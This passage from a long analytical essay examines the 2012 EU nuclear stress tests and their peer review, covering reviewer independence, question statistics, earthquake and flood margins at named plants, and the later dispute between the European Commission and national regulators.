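The review's rules were better evidence of independence. Reviewers could not judge their own country, either in Luxembourg or during the visits. Thirteen experts came from the seven countries without plants under review, whose governments had no national reactors to defend. The Commission sent another 14 and had two members on every visiting team, one of them the rapporteur. Each team chose which plant to visit and made the final decision on its report, which was published.

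Other qualified reviewers would also have been hard to find. Few people outside the regulators, the operators and the reactor manufacturers know how to judge an earthquake analysis for a nuclear plant, and of these three groups the regulators had the weakest conflicts of interest. Even Renneberg and colleagues accepted that a European report on nuclear safety needed the expertise of the national authorities and their technical support organisations.

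The only conflict-of-interest rule that the Board described barred reviewers from reviewing their own country, but it did not address reciprocity. Two thirds of the reviewers came from countries that were under review in the same three months. A reviewer who harshly criticized another regulator in March knew that its staff might be writing about the reviewer's own country that week.

The visited country also had to confirm its visiting team. The Board did not mention any country refusing a reviewer, but this is weak reassurance, because officials who needed the host's approval had a reason to leave out anyone likely to cause trouble. The Board also considered each country's preferences about whose report it would review. Some preferences may have been harmless, such as wanting to examine a familiar type of reactor, but others could have steered critical reviewers away from particular countries.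 The Board did not explain how much weight it gave these preferences.

The reviews had to depend partly on consent, because no reviewer had a legal right to enter a foreign regulator's offices. The countries had volunteered and could have refused. ENSREG still relies on consent when it offers peer reviews to countries outside the EU, which its *Nuclear safety stress tests* page says are based on prior agreements with their regulators. *Stress-Testing Europe* (2018), a paper in the journal *Minerva*, describes the tests as a form of European intervention that stabilised the existing regulatory boundaries while "extending the European gaze". That fits the peer review well, because foreign experts could read and question a regulator's work as never before, but the regulator's powers and duties did not change.

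Consensus may have softened the findings more than any of the rules on membership did. The topical teams and the visiting teams both discussed each country until they agreed. Suppose, for illustration, that each member of a team has a 10% chance of objecting to a particular criticism, independently of the others, and that one objection is enough to remove it. The criticism survives with a probability of 0.9^8, or about 43%, in a team of eight, and 0.9^23, or about 9%, in a topical team of 23. Real reviewers persuade one another and reword sentences instead of deleting them, so the true losses were surely smaller. But a criticism that everyone must accept still tends to be milder than the one its author first wrote. Consensus also made it harder for a regulator to dismiss a finding as the view of one hostile reviewer.

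The heads of the regulators under review sat on ENSREG, which endorsed the Board's report on 26 April. In *Stress tests and Peer Review Process* (2012), ENSREG and the European Commission called the stress tests and the peer review "a rigorous review". Austria was well placed to judge, since it had a seat on the Board and had asked more questions than almost any other country, and it abstained from the endorsement. World Nuclear News and Modern Power Systems (2012) both reported the abstention without giving Austria's reasons.

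The published results suggest that the reviewers were polite but willing to criticise. The Board wrote that all the participating countries "deserve recognition for the serious work that has been done", which is not how an outside auditor usually writes. But the reviewers also recommended that France, the chairman's own country, start using a method for estimating earthquake risk that its regulator had applied at only a few plants. They would probably have left that out if they had been protecting the group's leading members.

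The review could find a regulator's technical mistakes, but it could reveal little about whether the regulator was captured. If foreign reviewers had examined NISA, they would have asked for the return period behind the plant's tsunami height, and a weak answer might have embarrassed the agency into looking again. They would have had little chance of discovering that NISA had helped electricity companies to fill public symposiums with supporters, because their task was to check each national report against ENSREG's instructions, look for important problems that others had missed and identify strengths, weaknesses and useful proposals. A captured regulator with competent engineers could have written a good report and received a favourable review.

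### What the question counts show

The Board published figures on who asked the written questions. They are among the few hard numbers that bear on whether outsiders mattered. Grouped by where the reviewers came from, they look like this:

| Who put the questions | Reviewers | Questions | Questions per reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission | 14 | 399 | 28.5 |
| Seven EU countries not under review | 13 | 322 | 24.8 |
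| Croatia, whose experts were observers | 0 | 16 | not applicable |
| 17 countries under review | 53 | 1,277 | 24.1 |
| Total | 80 | 2,014 | 25.2 |

The Commission and the eight countries not under review, including Croatia, asked 737 questions, or 37% of the total. The Commission alone asked 399, more than twice as many as any country. Renneberg and colleagues had predicted that it could not make up for the regulators' lack of independence, because it had no technical expertise of its own in judging plant safety. The number of questions it asked makes that prediction look too strong, although it does not show how expert the questions were. Renneberg and colleagues also had reservations about the Commission because it was responsible for both nuclear safety and promoting nuclear energy.

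Outsiders made up about a third of the reviewers and asked slightly more than their share of the questions. But coming from a country with nothing under review did not by itself lead a reviewer to ask more. Among the seven such EU countries, Austria's three experts asked 147 questions, almost half the group's total. The ten experts from the other six asked 175, fewer per person than reviewers from countries under review.

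Among individual countries, Ukraine asked the most questions, with 175 from three reviewers. Germany asked 148. Sweden asked only 7, though it also had three reviewers, one of whom led the team on loss of power and cooling. Ukraine has reactors of its own, so participants with reactors did not all keep quiet.

Still, counting questions is a crude way to measure scrutiny. A question about a missing page number counts the same as one that undermines a whole flood analysis. Several reviewers may have asked the same thing, which would explain why the secretariat grouped the questions before sending them out. The count also leaves out questions asked aloud in Luxembourg and during the country visits, so Sweden's experts may have asked many questions in person despite submitting none in writing.

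The number of questions a country received is weak evidence about its plants. Spain received 175 and Belgium 174, the two highest totals. Slovenia received 139 for one reactor and France 144 for 58. Ukraine, with 15 reactors, received 88, two fewer than the Netherlands, which has one. Each country had submitted a single national report, and reviewers seem to have asked about that report regardless of how many reactors it covered.

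Reviewers asked 931 questions about severe accident management, 587 about loss of power and cooling, and 422 about natural hazards. Another 74 concerned the general quality of the reports. The Board found the national reports least consistent on natural hazards, although that drew the fewest questions of the three topics.

The annex shows how many questions each country asked and received, but not who questioned whom. To test whether regulators went easy on each other, a reader would need to know, for example, how many of France's 108 questions went to the countries whose experts were reviewing France. The questions and answers would be even more useful. Renneberg and colleagues had recommended in October 2011 that all of them be documented and published, but the Board's report contains only the totals.

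### The cost in staff and time

At a ministerial conference on nuclear safety in Fukushima in December 2012, the Board's chairman estimated that the stress tests and the peer review together had taken about 500 person-years of work (Jamet 2012, *The European stress tests, peer review and follow-up actions*). That is roughly three person-years for each reactor.

Even if all 80 foreign reviewers had worked on nothing else from 1 January to 25 April, they would have spent about 25 person-years, or 5% of the total effort. Most of the rest must have gone into the assessments by operators and national regulators, and into answering the reviewers' questions. So a peer review takes little work compared with the assessments it examines, but it draws on the same few specialists, who can't inspect reactors at home while they are reviewing those abroad.

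The review was short, though it took up much of the regulators' time. The Board wrote that neither the stress test reports nor the peer review could provide an exhaustive check of the plants' safety provisions, and that the process could not replace the national regulators' more detailed work. Most participants judged the review very positively, and the Board wanted a follow-up. It asked ENSREG to organise this within existing arrangements rather than create new ones, because it considered the review "an exceptional exercise, which cannot be reproduced frequently".

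## What did the review show about uneven rigour among regulators?

All 17 countries worked from the same instructions and to the same deadline, so the reviewers could compare their answers. They found that regulators had followed the instructions closely on some topics and loosely on others, and that a few plants fell well below the usual European level. It is harder to tell which of these differences came from the regulators, because plants also differ in age and design, and engineers understand some hazards better than others.

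### Earthquakes, floods and weather

Engineers have two established ways of finding out how much shaking a plant can take beyond its design basis. In a *seismic margin assessment*, they estimate the shaking at which each vital pump, pipe and cabinet would probably fail, and so find the weakest items. A *seismic probabilistic safety analysis* combines similar estimates with the chance of earthquakes of each size. According to the Stress Test Peer Review Board, nearly half the countries did neither and cited only a generic margin. That figure may be too low, because the same report also says that the majority made only a general claim about margins and that most countries had not completed a formal earthquake analysis.

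A general claim that a plant has strength to spare may well be true without identifying what to repair. In Finland, where the case for earthquake safety rested on a probabilistic analysis, operators were replacing relays whose contacts might rattle open in an earthquake and fitting steel racks for batteries. A country that had only asserted a margin had no such list of repairs.

Few countries raised the assumed flood level in steps, as ENSREG had asked. Many of the others argued that a flood above the design basis was too unlikely to examine, although they were supposed to ignore likelihood. The Board did not name the countries that skipped the exercise, but some can be identified from the country summaries the European Commission published in October 2012. Reviewers found "no satisfactory evidence" that British plants could withstand a flood beyond their design basis. For Sweden, they recommended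 a more detailed flood analysis to look for cliff edges.

The assessments were weakest on extreme weather. Some countries had judged their plants only against recent weather records. Belgium's plants were designed for extreme weather with a return period of about 100 years, and the reviewers recommended considering 10,000 years. In Spain, the return periods for heavy rain and extreme temperatures varied from one site to another.

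Countries did much better at assessing the loss of power and cooling. All of them estimated how long their plants could last without either, and the Board judged that practically all had done so properly. Most of the confusion was over terminology. Some countries used "station blackout" to mean the loss of all alternating-current power, while others meant only the loss of the sources that protect against design-basis accidents. The reviewers ignored the labels and looked at what each country had analysed.

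The short deadline, which the Board suggested as a possible reason for the missing flood analysis, can't be the main reason, because the same regulators did good work on blackouts by the same date. They had better material to start from on blackouts, since international standards and detailed national rules already covered electrical supply, but they had not generally required operators to analyse earthquakes and floods beyond the design basis.

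The lack of a method is a good excuse for uneven rigour only in assessing weather hazards. The IAEA published its new guidance on weather and flood hazards on 1 December 2011, a month before the national reports were due. But the Board described the methods for earthquakes as well established, and it thought the flood exercise was practicable and an easy way to gain valuable insight.

Most of Europe's regulators therefore shared this weakness. The reviewers could see it because ENSREG had written a method in advance and few countries had followed it. If the reviewers had only compared the regulators with one another, the omission would have looked normal.

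### What a return period means over forty years

The reviewers wanted every plant's design basis to cover earthquakes and floods so severe that they have a 1 in 10,000 chance of occurring in any year. Almost every country already used that level as a minimum, but a few cases fell short.

The calculation is the same as for the imaginary riverside plant. An event with a return period of T years has a chance of 1 − (1 − 1/T)^40 of happening at least once in 40 years. For a 400-year flood, that is 1 − 0.9975^40, or about 9.5%.

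| Return period | Where it appeared in the stress tests | Chance of at least one in 40 years |
|---|---|---|
| 100 years | Extreme weather, Belgium | 33% |
| 400 years | Flood protection, Tihange, Belgium | 9.5% |
| 1,000 years | Design earthquake, Romania | 3.9% |
| 4,000 years | Legal standard for the dykes around Borssele, the Netherlands | 1.0% |
| 10,000 years | The level that the reviewers wanted everywhere | 0.4% |

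These are the chances that an event reaches the stated size, but a plant with a good margin may survive it. The formula also assumes that the hazard stays constant from year to year, which is doubtful for rivers and weather in a changing climate.

### Tihange

Tihange has three reactors beside the river Meuse, and one flood would reach them all at once. In 2012 its design protected it only against floods with a return period of up to 400 years. Over 40 years, it was therefore about 24 times as likely to meet a flood beyond its protection as a plant built to the 10,000-year level. Belgium had already decided to adopt the 10,000-year flood as the new design basis and planned new defences, so the reviewers mainly urged the regulator to make sure the work was completed.

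Of the named cases, this one is the most likely to reflect leniency by the regulator. Many regulators had long used the 10,000-year level to reassess older plants, so the method was available. The first reactor at Tihange had been running for 36 years, long enough for three of the ten-yearly safety reviews that every participating country now carries out, which normally cover natural hazards. Neither the Commission nor the Board explained why the gap had lasted so long.

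But FANC, the Belgian regulator, had also added questions about aircraft crashes and cyber attacks that the EU did not require. It was strict about these threats but slow about another kind, so a single grade for it is hard to justify.

### Cernavoda and the Romanian earthquake

Romania's only nuclear plant, Cernavoda, was designed to withstand an earthquake with a 1 in 1,000 chance of occurring in any year. The Commission considered this consistent with international minimum levels but behind current European practice.

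That makes the plant look weaker than it was. The Romanian analysis had checked the equipment needed for a safe shutdown against much stronger shaking, from an earthquake with a return period of 20,000 years. Such an earthquake has about a 0.2% chance of happening within a 40-year period. So although the design basis was old, the plant had a considerable safety margin, at least for that equipment.

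The reviewers found that Romania had not set a level of shaking above which the operator must shut the plant down and inspect it for damage, and they called this a critical issue. Many regulators abroad set such a level, well below the design earthquake. Earthquakes of magnitude above 7.4 strike Romania's Vrancea zone about once every 50 years, so the chance of at least one in 40 years is about 55%.

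The lack of such a rule reflects directly on the regulator, which could write one without new construction or research. But a comparison of design earthquakes hardly shows this gap, and it draws attention to Romania for a less important figure.

### France and the missing probabilities

The French regulator, ASN, had ordered an ambitious set of new safety equipment. The reviewers thought its planned improvements adequate but criticised its methods. French engineers chose design earthquakes deterministically, which roughly means that they took the strongest earthquakes known in a region, assumed that one would strike as near to the plant as the geology allows, and added a margin. This method doesn't estimate how likely the resulting earthquake is. Only three French plants, Saint-Alban, Flamanville and Civaux, also had a probabilistic analysis.

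The reviewers recommended that ASN consider introducing probabilistic analysis for new reactors and for future revisions at existing ones. Without it, nobody could tell whether a French plant's design earthquake had a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 2,000.

They also thought that Électricité de France (EDF), which runs the country's reactors, had estimated its margins only roughly. EDF had tested its plants on paper against one and a half times the design earthquake. ASN reported that this test found no failure in the systems that perform the fundamental safety functions, though ASN had remarks about how EDF had applied the approach. ASN nevertheless concluded in its *Complementary safety assessments* that the margins were satisfactory, citing cautious design values and repeated revisions of the earthquake risk.

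France had a better defence of its approach to floods. Its experts calculated a flood with a yearly chance of 1 in 1,000, then added a margin or combined it with other conditions. They told the reviewers that nobody could calculate a 10,000-year flood with enough confidence, except in special cases such as small river basins. This argument seems serious, because most river records are short. A regulator who won't give a 10,000-year figure may understand its uncertainty better than one who accepts whatever figure the operator extrapolates. ASN had also made operators reassess flood protection after water entered the Le Blayais plant in 1999. The reviewers recommended that France compare its method with those of other countries, but did not call it wrong.

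The French approach belongs to a legal and technical tradition, and I would not read it as indulgence towards EDF, but it may be outdated. Austria's environment agency, the Umweltbundesamt, considered a purely deterministic design earthquake no longer state of the art in a later report on natural hazards, written for Austria's part in a consultation on French plants.

Greenpeace, which opposes nuclear power, argued the other side in its *Critical Review of EU Stress Tests* (2012). It said that probabilistic analysis is not a sufficient basis for declaring a plant safe, and that operators should exclude an accident only if they can prove it physically impossible. The two positions are fairly close, since the Board wanted both kinds of analysis and the Commission wrote that a low calculated risk should not be a reason to leave out an accident with very grave consequences.

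### Rules and goals

The Board divided regulators into two legal traditions. Most countries are prescriptive, with rules that specify how an operator must prove a plant safe and which hazard values to use. The others set goals and let the operator choose how to meet them, provided it can justify the choice. The Board thought either approach could work if somebody checked that the assumptions were cautious enough. It did not list the countries in each tradition, so the report does not show whether one did better.

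Britain is the usual example of goal-setting regulation, and its summary shows a typical drawback. The design earthquakes for British sites came from different methods used at different times in the 1980s and 1990s. Operators inferred that plants could survive stronger earthquakes but did not quantify how much stronger. The reviewers asked the British regulator, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), to clarify what it required on flooding.

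Britain's gas-cooled reactors also heat up slowly after losing power, which gives staff many hours to act. The reviewers warned against using this as a reason not to install permanent equipment.

Still, ONR had already raised the missing flood margins as a finding in its own national report. A less demanding regulator could have accepted the operators' assurances, leaving the reviewers less to quote.

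### A tenth of g

Engineers measure earthquake shaking by the ground's peak acceleration, in units of *g*, the acceleration of a falling object. The IAEA recommends that plants withstand at least 0.1 g, even where a local study suggests that the worst shaking to expect is weaker. Germany, Lithuania and the Netherlands had not fully adopted that minimum. Lithuania's reactors had closed, and its spent fuel stores could withstand 0.1 g. The Netherlands was about to use the minimum in a new analysis. Some German sites used lower values, and the reviewers recommended that the regulator consider raising them.

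The Commission named only those three countries as exceptions. But the reviewers also recommended extra checks at 0.1 g in Finland, and the Commission's own reactor-by-reactor table marks all four Finnish reactors on this point.

A value below 0.1 g is weak evidence of leniency, because these countries have little earthquake activity and a careful local study could produce a smaller number. The IAEA sets a minimum because such a study can miss an earthquake that nobody has recorded. If the regulators were at fault, it was for trusting their own calculations too much.

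Six plants in northern Germany had no instruments for recording earthquakes because nobody required them. Dukovany in the Czech Republic, Borssele in the Netherlands, Oskarshamn in Sweden and all the plants in Ukraine also lacked them. All of these sites planned to install them. A leaked European Commission draft mistakenly listed Dukovany, Borssele, Oskarshamn and the Ukrainian plants as the only ones that had the instruments, and left out the German plants.

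### Half an hour at Olkiluoto and Forsmark

After a complete blackout with no countermeasures, the fuel in a large pressurised-water reactor, the most common type in Europe, typically exceeds its safe temperature limit in one to four hours. In a small one, this takes about ten hours. The estimate was 30 to 40 minutes for Olkiluoto 1 and 2 in Finland and Forsmark 1 and 2 in Sweden, which together made up about 3% of the 132 reactors then operating in the EU.

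All four reactors have this weakness because of their design. They are boiling-water reactors from the same Swedish manufacturer, and all their core cooling pumps run on electricity. They have no steam-driven pump that can keep running after the diesel generators fail, as the imaginary riverside plant does. Finland's other plant, Loviisa, has a different design and did not have the problem, although the same regulator supervises both Finnish plants. The two regulators that supervise the shared design both reported the weakness.

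The regulators bear some responsibility even for weaknesses in a reactor's design, because they can order an operator to add equipment. Finland's regulator, STUK, had asked for a plan to remove heat from the Olkiluoto reactors during a total loss of alternating current. Both countries had nevertheless left the weakness in place for about thirty years.

The Commission's final text, unlike the leaked draft, states that the estimate used "conservative assumptions". The Board warned that some countries had used more pessimistic assumptions than others, and that real times could be considerably longer. The countries' times are therefore not directly comparable.

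Batteries show how large the effect can be. The Board found that plant batteries are typically designed to last one to three hours, but that they lasted six to nine in tests at some plants. Suppose the imaginary riverside plant's eight-hour battery life comes from such a test, and the battery was designed to last only two. A regulator who accepts the tested figure would report about 11 hours before fuel damage in the flood that knocks out the generators. A stricter regulator, who counts only the design figure, would report four or five hours for the same plant, and its country would look less safe in a table of results.

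### Accident guidelines and bunkers

Severe accident guidelines tell staff what to do once fuel is being damaged. They cost little compared with pumps and buildings, so gaps in them ought to say more about operators and regulators than about plant design. Fukushima had shown that they need to cover reactors that are shut down, because fuel in an open reactor or a storage pool can overheat too. The Commission's comparison for 2012 looks like this:

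| State of severe accident guidelines | Countries |
|---|---|
| Cover all operating states | Belgium, the Netherlands, Slovenia, Sweden, Switzerland, and France for its 900-megawatt reactors |
| Cover all states, but three of four reactors still lacked some equipment | Hungary |
| Cover reactors at power only | Most other countries, such as Bulgaria and the Czech Republic |
| Still in development at some plants | Germany, Spain |
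| Below international standards | United Kingdom |
| Not yet written, with emergency procedures only for reactors at power | Ukraine |

Germany would rank near the top in a review of equipment but would be marked down in a review of documents. Only one German plant had a finished set of severe accident guidelines for reactors at power, and no plant had one for shutdown. Yet German plants had long had special pumps, filtered vents and devices that remove hydrogen, and the industry had run a nuclear intervention force since 1977.

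The categories are also rough. The Commission listed Sweden among the countries with complete guidelines, but its summary for Sweden recommended extending accident programmes to all plant states, including the spent fuel pools.

Equipment varied just as much. The Board counted over a third of Europe's plants as having a hardened core, a small, protected set of safety systems separate from the rest. The Commission listed Belgium, Switzerland, Germany and Finland's Loviisa plant as having one. Slovenia planned something somewhat similar, and France had just ordered its operator to build one.

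Reactor design explains much of this pattern. Bunkered cooling systems were standard in one generation of German designs, including Borssele in the Netherlands and Trillo in Spain. The Commission named no other Spanish plant that had them, though one regulator oversees all the plants in Spain. In Switzerland, however, every plant had bunkered systems, including older American designs that operators had to modify, which suggests years of steady pressure from the regulator.

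### One design under four regulators

The fairest test of regulators would compare plants of the same design in different countries. One good case in the stress tests is the VVER-440/213, a Soviet-designed pressurised-water reactor that runs in Hungary, the Czech Republic, Slovakia and Ukraine.

By 2012 the four countries had made uneven progress in preparing for severe accidents. Hungary had installed devices to remove hydrogen in all its reactors, and its guidelines covered every operating state. The Czech Dukovany plant also had such devices, but they were sized for less severe accidents, and Czech guidelines covered only reactors at power. Slovakia had yet to put most of its severe accident measures in place, although it had brought forward the deadline at its Mochovce plant from 2018 to 2015. Ukraine still had to write its guidelines.

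Hungary's lead is clearly connected to its regulator, which had made severe accident measures a condition for running reactors beyond their original lifetime. The reviewers called that decision commendable. This is probably the best evidence in the review that a regulator's choice made plants safer.

This is only one comparison, though, and money and timing surely mattered. The Hungarian reactors were close to the end of their original lifetime, which gave the regulator unusual leverage. Hungary was also behind on another measure. It had no plan for filtered vents, and the reviewers recommended either those or a special cooling system for the containment.

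### Why the results gave no ranking

The Board published no scores and did not rank the countries. Nuclear Engineering International pointed out that the Commission's documents did compare countries, while each country report covered only one. The closest thing to a ranking is an annex in which the Commission marked every reactor against a list of ten possible shortcomings and five good practices.

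The number of shortcomings and good practices listed for a reactor is not a reliable measure of its regulator's rigour. Each of the two older Olkiluoto reactors has six shortcomings, although the reviewers praised Finland's "detailed and strict legal basis" for managing severe accidents. Doel 3 in Belgium has four good practices and one shortcoming, the lack of a filtered vent. The annex listing these findings came out in October 2012, two months after the Belgian regulator announced thousands of flaws in Doel 3's pressure vessel.

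The number of recommendations is no better as a measure. Germany and Switzerland each received two, the United Kingdom twelve and Sweden seventeen. Six different teams drafted the country reports, and they seem to have worked at different levels of detail. The Dutch list includes an item as minor as clearly labelling the keys to rooms in a bunkered building.

More seriously, good regulation can make the results look worse. When Slovenia updated its earthquake hazard assessment, its margins shrank. A country that kept an old assessment could go on reporting the old margin. The British flood findings and the pessimistic blackout times have the same problem. Readers who took a long list of weaknesses as a sign of a weak regulator would sometimes have faulted a regulator for being honest.

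The reviewers also had very little time to check the reports. The Board admitted that they could get only a "snapshot" during the country visits and found it difficult to judge whether plants really met their requirements. Its finding that no plant appeared to breach its licence therefore rests largely on what the national regulators had written. A licence can also set weak requirements, as at Tihange, which complied with its licence when its defences covered only a 400-year flood.

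The tests' scope further limited what the review could show. In a study of plants in Bulgaria, Hungary, Romania and Ukraine, the Wiener Umweltanwaltschaft, Vienna's office for environmental advocacy, stressed that the tests could not take into account some key safety issues, such as a plant's ability to prevent accidents. The tests also did not cover how often a regulator inspects, how it reacts when an operator delays, or whether its staff can stand up to a ministry. The Commission's criticism of regulators' legal independence came from its review of EU law, and the engineering comparisons neither support nor weaken it.

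The Board considered the differences between countries acceptable in the circumstances and wrote that they had not affected the outcome. That conclusion is reasonable if the aim was to find improvements, because even countries with vague claims about margins identified useful work. It is much less convincing if the aim was to tell citizens whether a neighbouring country's regulator was as strict as their own, because the review showed that regulators asked operators for different amounts of proof.

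### Four recommendations for Europe

Besides its advice to individual countries, the Board made four recommendations for Europe as a whole:

- **Natural hazards:** WENRA should write guidance on assessing earthquakes, floods and extreme weather, and on measuring margins and cliff edges.
- **Periodic safety review:** ENSREG should stress its importance and the need to re-evaluate natural hazards at least every ten years.
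- **Containment:** national regulators should consider urgently carrying out the recognised measures that keep the containment intact.
- **Extreme events:** national regulators should consider measures that prevent accidents caused by natural hazards beyond the design basis and limit the damage if one happens. Examples are bunkered equipment, protected mobile generators and rescue teams that can arrive quickly.

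The recommendation on natural hazards, which responds to the uneven margins, is that regulators should agree on a method before the next comparison. It does not specify how large a margin a plant should have, so it would make results easier to compare but would not settle which plants were good enough.

The recommendation on containment is the more embarrassing one because, as the Board noted, experts had studied the subject extensively after earlier accidents and had already identified possible improvements. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in the United States in 1979, the Swedish government decided that every Swedish plant must be able to withstand a melted core without casualties or serious contamination of the land. Operators fitted filtered vents, most of them in the 1980s, that let through no more than one five-hundredth of the radioactive material they were meant to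 catch.

Filtered venting was a mature method, and countries had had decades to adopt it. Reactor design explains part of the difference between them, since a vent that suits one containment may not suit another. In 2012 Hungary and Slovakia still had no plan to install filtered vents. Slovakia intended to control containment pressure without venting, and the reviewers asked for further proof that this would work.

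## Why did the Commission and the regulators disagree about the results?

The European Commission and the national regulators jointly endorsed the peer review report in April 2012. Six months later the Commission published its own conclusions from the same evidence, and the French and British regulators publicly objected to them. The two sides differed little over the facts. They mostly disagreed about what a nuclear plant should be compared with and who had the right to make the comparison.

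### From April to September 2012

On 26 April, the day ENSREG endorsed the report, energy commissioner Oettinger and ENSREG's chairman, Andrej Stritar, jointly welcomed it in a European Commission press release (2012). But Oettinger told journalists that almost a year of work had produced too little detail and too few numbers, according to AFP's *Brussels unhappy with Europe nuclear stress tests* (2012). "Going deep is more important than being fast," he said, and he postponed the final report from the summer to the autumn. He wanted more plant visits and more concrete information about aircraft crashes.

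In their joint statement that day, ENSREG and the European Commission also agreed that the Commission would write the final report, as its own communication to the EU's leaders based on the peer review report and an action plan. The Council of the European Union's *A comprehensive risk and safety assessment (stress tests) of nuclear plants* (2012), written in June by the officials who prepare ministers' meetings, described the same arrangement. Neither text gave the regulators a part in drafting the communication, which became one of their main complaints.

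The two sides also differed on whether the extra visits were part of the peer review. Nuclear Engineering International reported that they agreed on 3 July that the review was finished, and that the new visits, to sites the regulators would propose, would gather facts for later workshops on the improvements. But in October the European Commission counted those visits towards the review, writing that peer review teams had seen 23 sites in the EU. That figure matches 15 sites in March plus eight in September, and is about 40% of the EU's 58 sites.

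Meanwhile, Oettinger had raised the issue of the regulators' independence. At the public meeting on 8 May, he compared regulators with central banks and declined to "name and shame" the countries with weaker ones. According to Agence Europe, he said that regulators in some countries were completely independent and received no instructions, while in others "it could be improved". He promised a draft law before the end of the year, although the Commission had previously planned a review for 2015. The law was supposed to be based on the final results of the stress tests, which were still months away.

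### The leak of 1 October

ENSREG spent most of its 27 September meeting on the Commission's draft communication, which it had not officially received. World Nuclear News' *Leaked report sparks stress test debate* includes a 1 October statement by ENSREG's new chairman, Tero Varjoranta of Finland. He said that some members knew what was in the draft, and that it had raised "major problems and concerns". The group had drawn up ten points for the final text, which it wanted to be "accurate and unbiased" and "carefully phrased and presented, to avoid undermining public confidence".

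The request about accuracy was reasonable. The one about public confidence was more awkward, because only two months earlier Japanese investigators had blamed a "myth of safety" for the poor preparation at Fukushima. Digges (2012), writing for the environmental group Bellona, took the second request as a sign of the nuclear industry's influence. It is weak evidence for that, since regulators have their own reasons to fear public alarm, but it shows that they were thinking about the effect of the findings as well as whether they were true.

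Varjoranta's statement came out on the day *Die Welt* in Germany and *Le Figaro* in France reported details of the draft. AFP's *EU vows 'no complacency' on nuclear plant defects* (2012) repeated *Die Welt*'s phrase "hundreds of defects", but The Independent's *Europe's 'dangerous' nuclear plants need €25bn safety refit* quoted a passage from the draft about hundreds of "technical upgrade measures". At the imaginary riverside plant, a fifth generator on the hillside would be an upgrade measure. The plant meets its licence without it, so an engineer would not call its absence a defect, though a neighbour downstream might.

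Some of the reported details were also wrong or doubtful:

- *Le Figaro* reported, according to EUobserver's *Leaked EU nuclear stress tests reveal hundreds of defects*, that 19 French reactors had no instruments for measuring earthquakes. The Commission's final list of plants without them does not include a single French one.
- DW's *Nuclear stress tests leaked* (2012) gave two reactors where staff would have less than an hour to act after a blackout. The draft had four, in two countries.
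- Several outlets put the cost of the improvements at €25 billion, which was the top of the Commission's range.

The Commission estimated that safety upgrades would cost €30 million to €200 million per reactor, and a total of €10 billion to €25 billion for the 132 reactors operating in the EU. Multiplying the first range by 132 gives about €4 billion to €26 billion, so the Commission must have assumed that few reactors would need only the cheapest work. It extrapolated its figures, including the total that made the most alarming headlines, from estimates that the French regulator, ASN, had published for France, and it wanted the other countries to confirm them.

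France looked worst in the coverage, with newspapers reporting failings at all 58 of its reactors. This is partly because France has so many reactors, as DW noted. It is probably also because French operators shared the same methods, so a single gap, such as the missing probabilistic analysis of earthquakes, would count against most of the country's reactors at once.

### What changed between the draft and the final text

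The Commission published its communication on 4 October, with a longer technical summary by its staff. Drafts of both had leaked. The newspapers quoted from the draft communication, and an undated draft of the technical summary also circulated, though it may not be the version that journalists had. Some of the wording changed:

| Subject | Leaked drafts | Final texts, 4 October 2012 |
|---|---|---|
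| Measures agreed after Three Mile Island and Chernobyl | "Urgent measures", still pending "even today, decades later" in "some member states" | Measures "globally agreed", still pending "in many instances" |
| Hardened core | Plants should consider one | Plants should consider one "as a good practice" |
| Safety margins at Tihange, Belgium | "Relatively low" | Relatively low for a 10,000-year flood |
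| Blackout at Olkiluoto and Forsmark | 30 to 40 minutes before the fuel overheats | The same, "using conservative assumptions" |
| Earthquake instruments | Present only at certain plants | Missing at those same plants, and at six in Germany |

Most of the changes made the text gentler or more precise. The change in the first row is harder to classify, because the final version dropped the reproach in "even today, decades later", but its "many instances" could be a broader claim than "some member states".

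The last row corrected the European Commission's mistake about earthquake instruments. Any of the regulators concerned would have spotted it at once, which supports their complaint that they were excluded. The mistake had been corrected three days after the leak, but the documents do not show who noticed it.

The European Commission also added notes to the technical summary referring readers to the national reports and peer review reports for a fuller account. It kept word for word the most serious technical criticism, that most countries' general claims about their margins left "no verifiable information" from which to work out improvements. The Commission's judgements stayed in, though the regulators may have hoped to remove them.

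### Two standards for the same plants

In the communication, the Commission repeated the regulators' conclusion that no plant had to close, and added that it was "not empowered to make assessments of this nature". It then wrote that practically all plants needed safety improvements.

Both statements can be true because the regulators and the Commission used different standards. A regulator deciding whether to close a plant asks if it is safe enough to run under its licence. The Commission compared plants with international guidance and with the best practice elsewhere in Europe, and by that standard nearly every plant lacked something. The riverside plant would be safe enough to run under its licence but would fall short of the Commission's standard.

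The Commission had good support for its most quoted criticism, about Three Mile Island and Chernobyl. The Peer Review Board's recommendation on containment was based on the same point, and three of the 17 countries still had no plan for filtered vents. The Commission turned the Board's polite recommendation into a statement about how long the work had been overdue.

The Commission also treated the differences between countries as a failing in their own right, though in the spring the Board had described them and judged them acceptable in the circumstances. It criticised the uneven use of IAEA guidance on earthquakes and floods, and wrote that some countries urgently needed to bring their probabilistic safety analyses up to international standards.

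The Commission and Belgium's regulator disagreed in a similar way over Doel 3. After the discovery of flaws in the reactor vessel, the regulator insisted that the stress test results were "still perfectly valid" and had served a different purpose. The Commission cited the case as proof that regulators must keep checking plants with the latest techniques and share what they find. The two positions are compatible, but the regulator was defending a finished exercise while the Commission wanted checks to continue.

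### The legal findings

The Commission's main finding in its legal review was that Europe had no consistent approach to regulating nuclear safety. The Nuclear Safety Directive of 2009 gave member states no procedure for agreeing on technical standards or on how to conduct safety reviews. Its list of the powers a regulator must have was not explicit enough, and its duties to inform the public were only general. The only check at EU level was the peer review of each country's legal framework.

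The Commission also found the guarantees of regulators' independence minimal, but it did not name the governments that had split regulation among several bodies or placed it inside a ministry, so readers could not look up whether a plant's regulator took instructions from a minister. Oettinger had not named any in May either. The Commission's staff did name every reactor in Europe and marked each one against a list of shortcomings, such as the lack of a filtered vent.

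The Commission had understandable reasons for that silence. It needed the same governments to accept a stronger directive, which it now promised for early 2013. It also had little evidence about how individual regulators behaved, because neither its legal review nor the stress tests had studied that. Still, Japan's regulator had been the clearest institutional failure at Fukushima, and the public learned less about Europe's regulators than about its pumps and generators.

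The legal findings were nevertheless the strongest part of the Commission's communication. The Commission could propose nuclear safety law, and it did not need inspectors to assess a directive. The French and British regulators did not dispute the findings in their replies.

### The French and British objections

ASN (2012) replied on 5 October. It praised the stress tests and the April report, and pointed out that the Commission had joined in adopting that report. But neither ASN nor the other regulators had taken part in preparing the October documents, and ASN did not know what method the Commission had used or which people and organisations were involved. It also wrote that the conclusions ignored important recommendations, such as those on accidents that strike several reactors on one site and on outside help that can reach a plant quickly.

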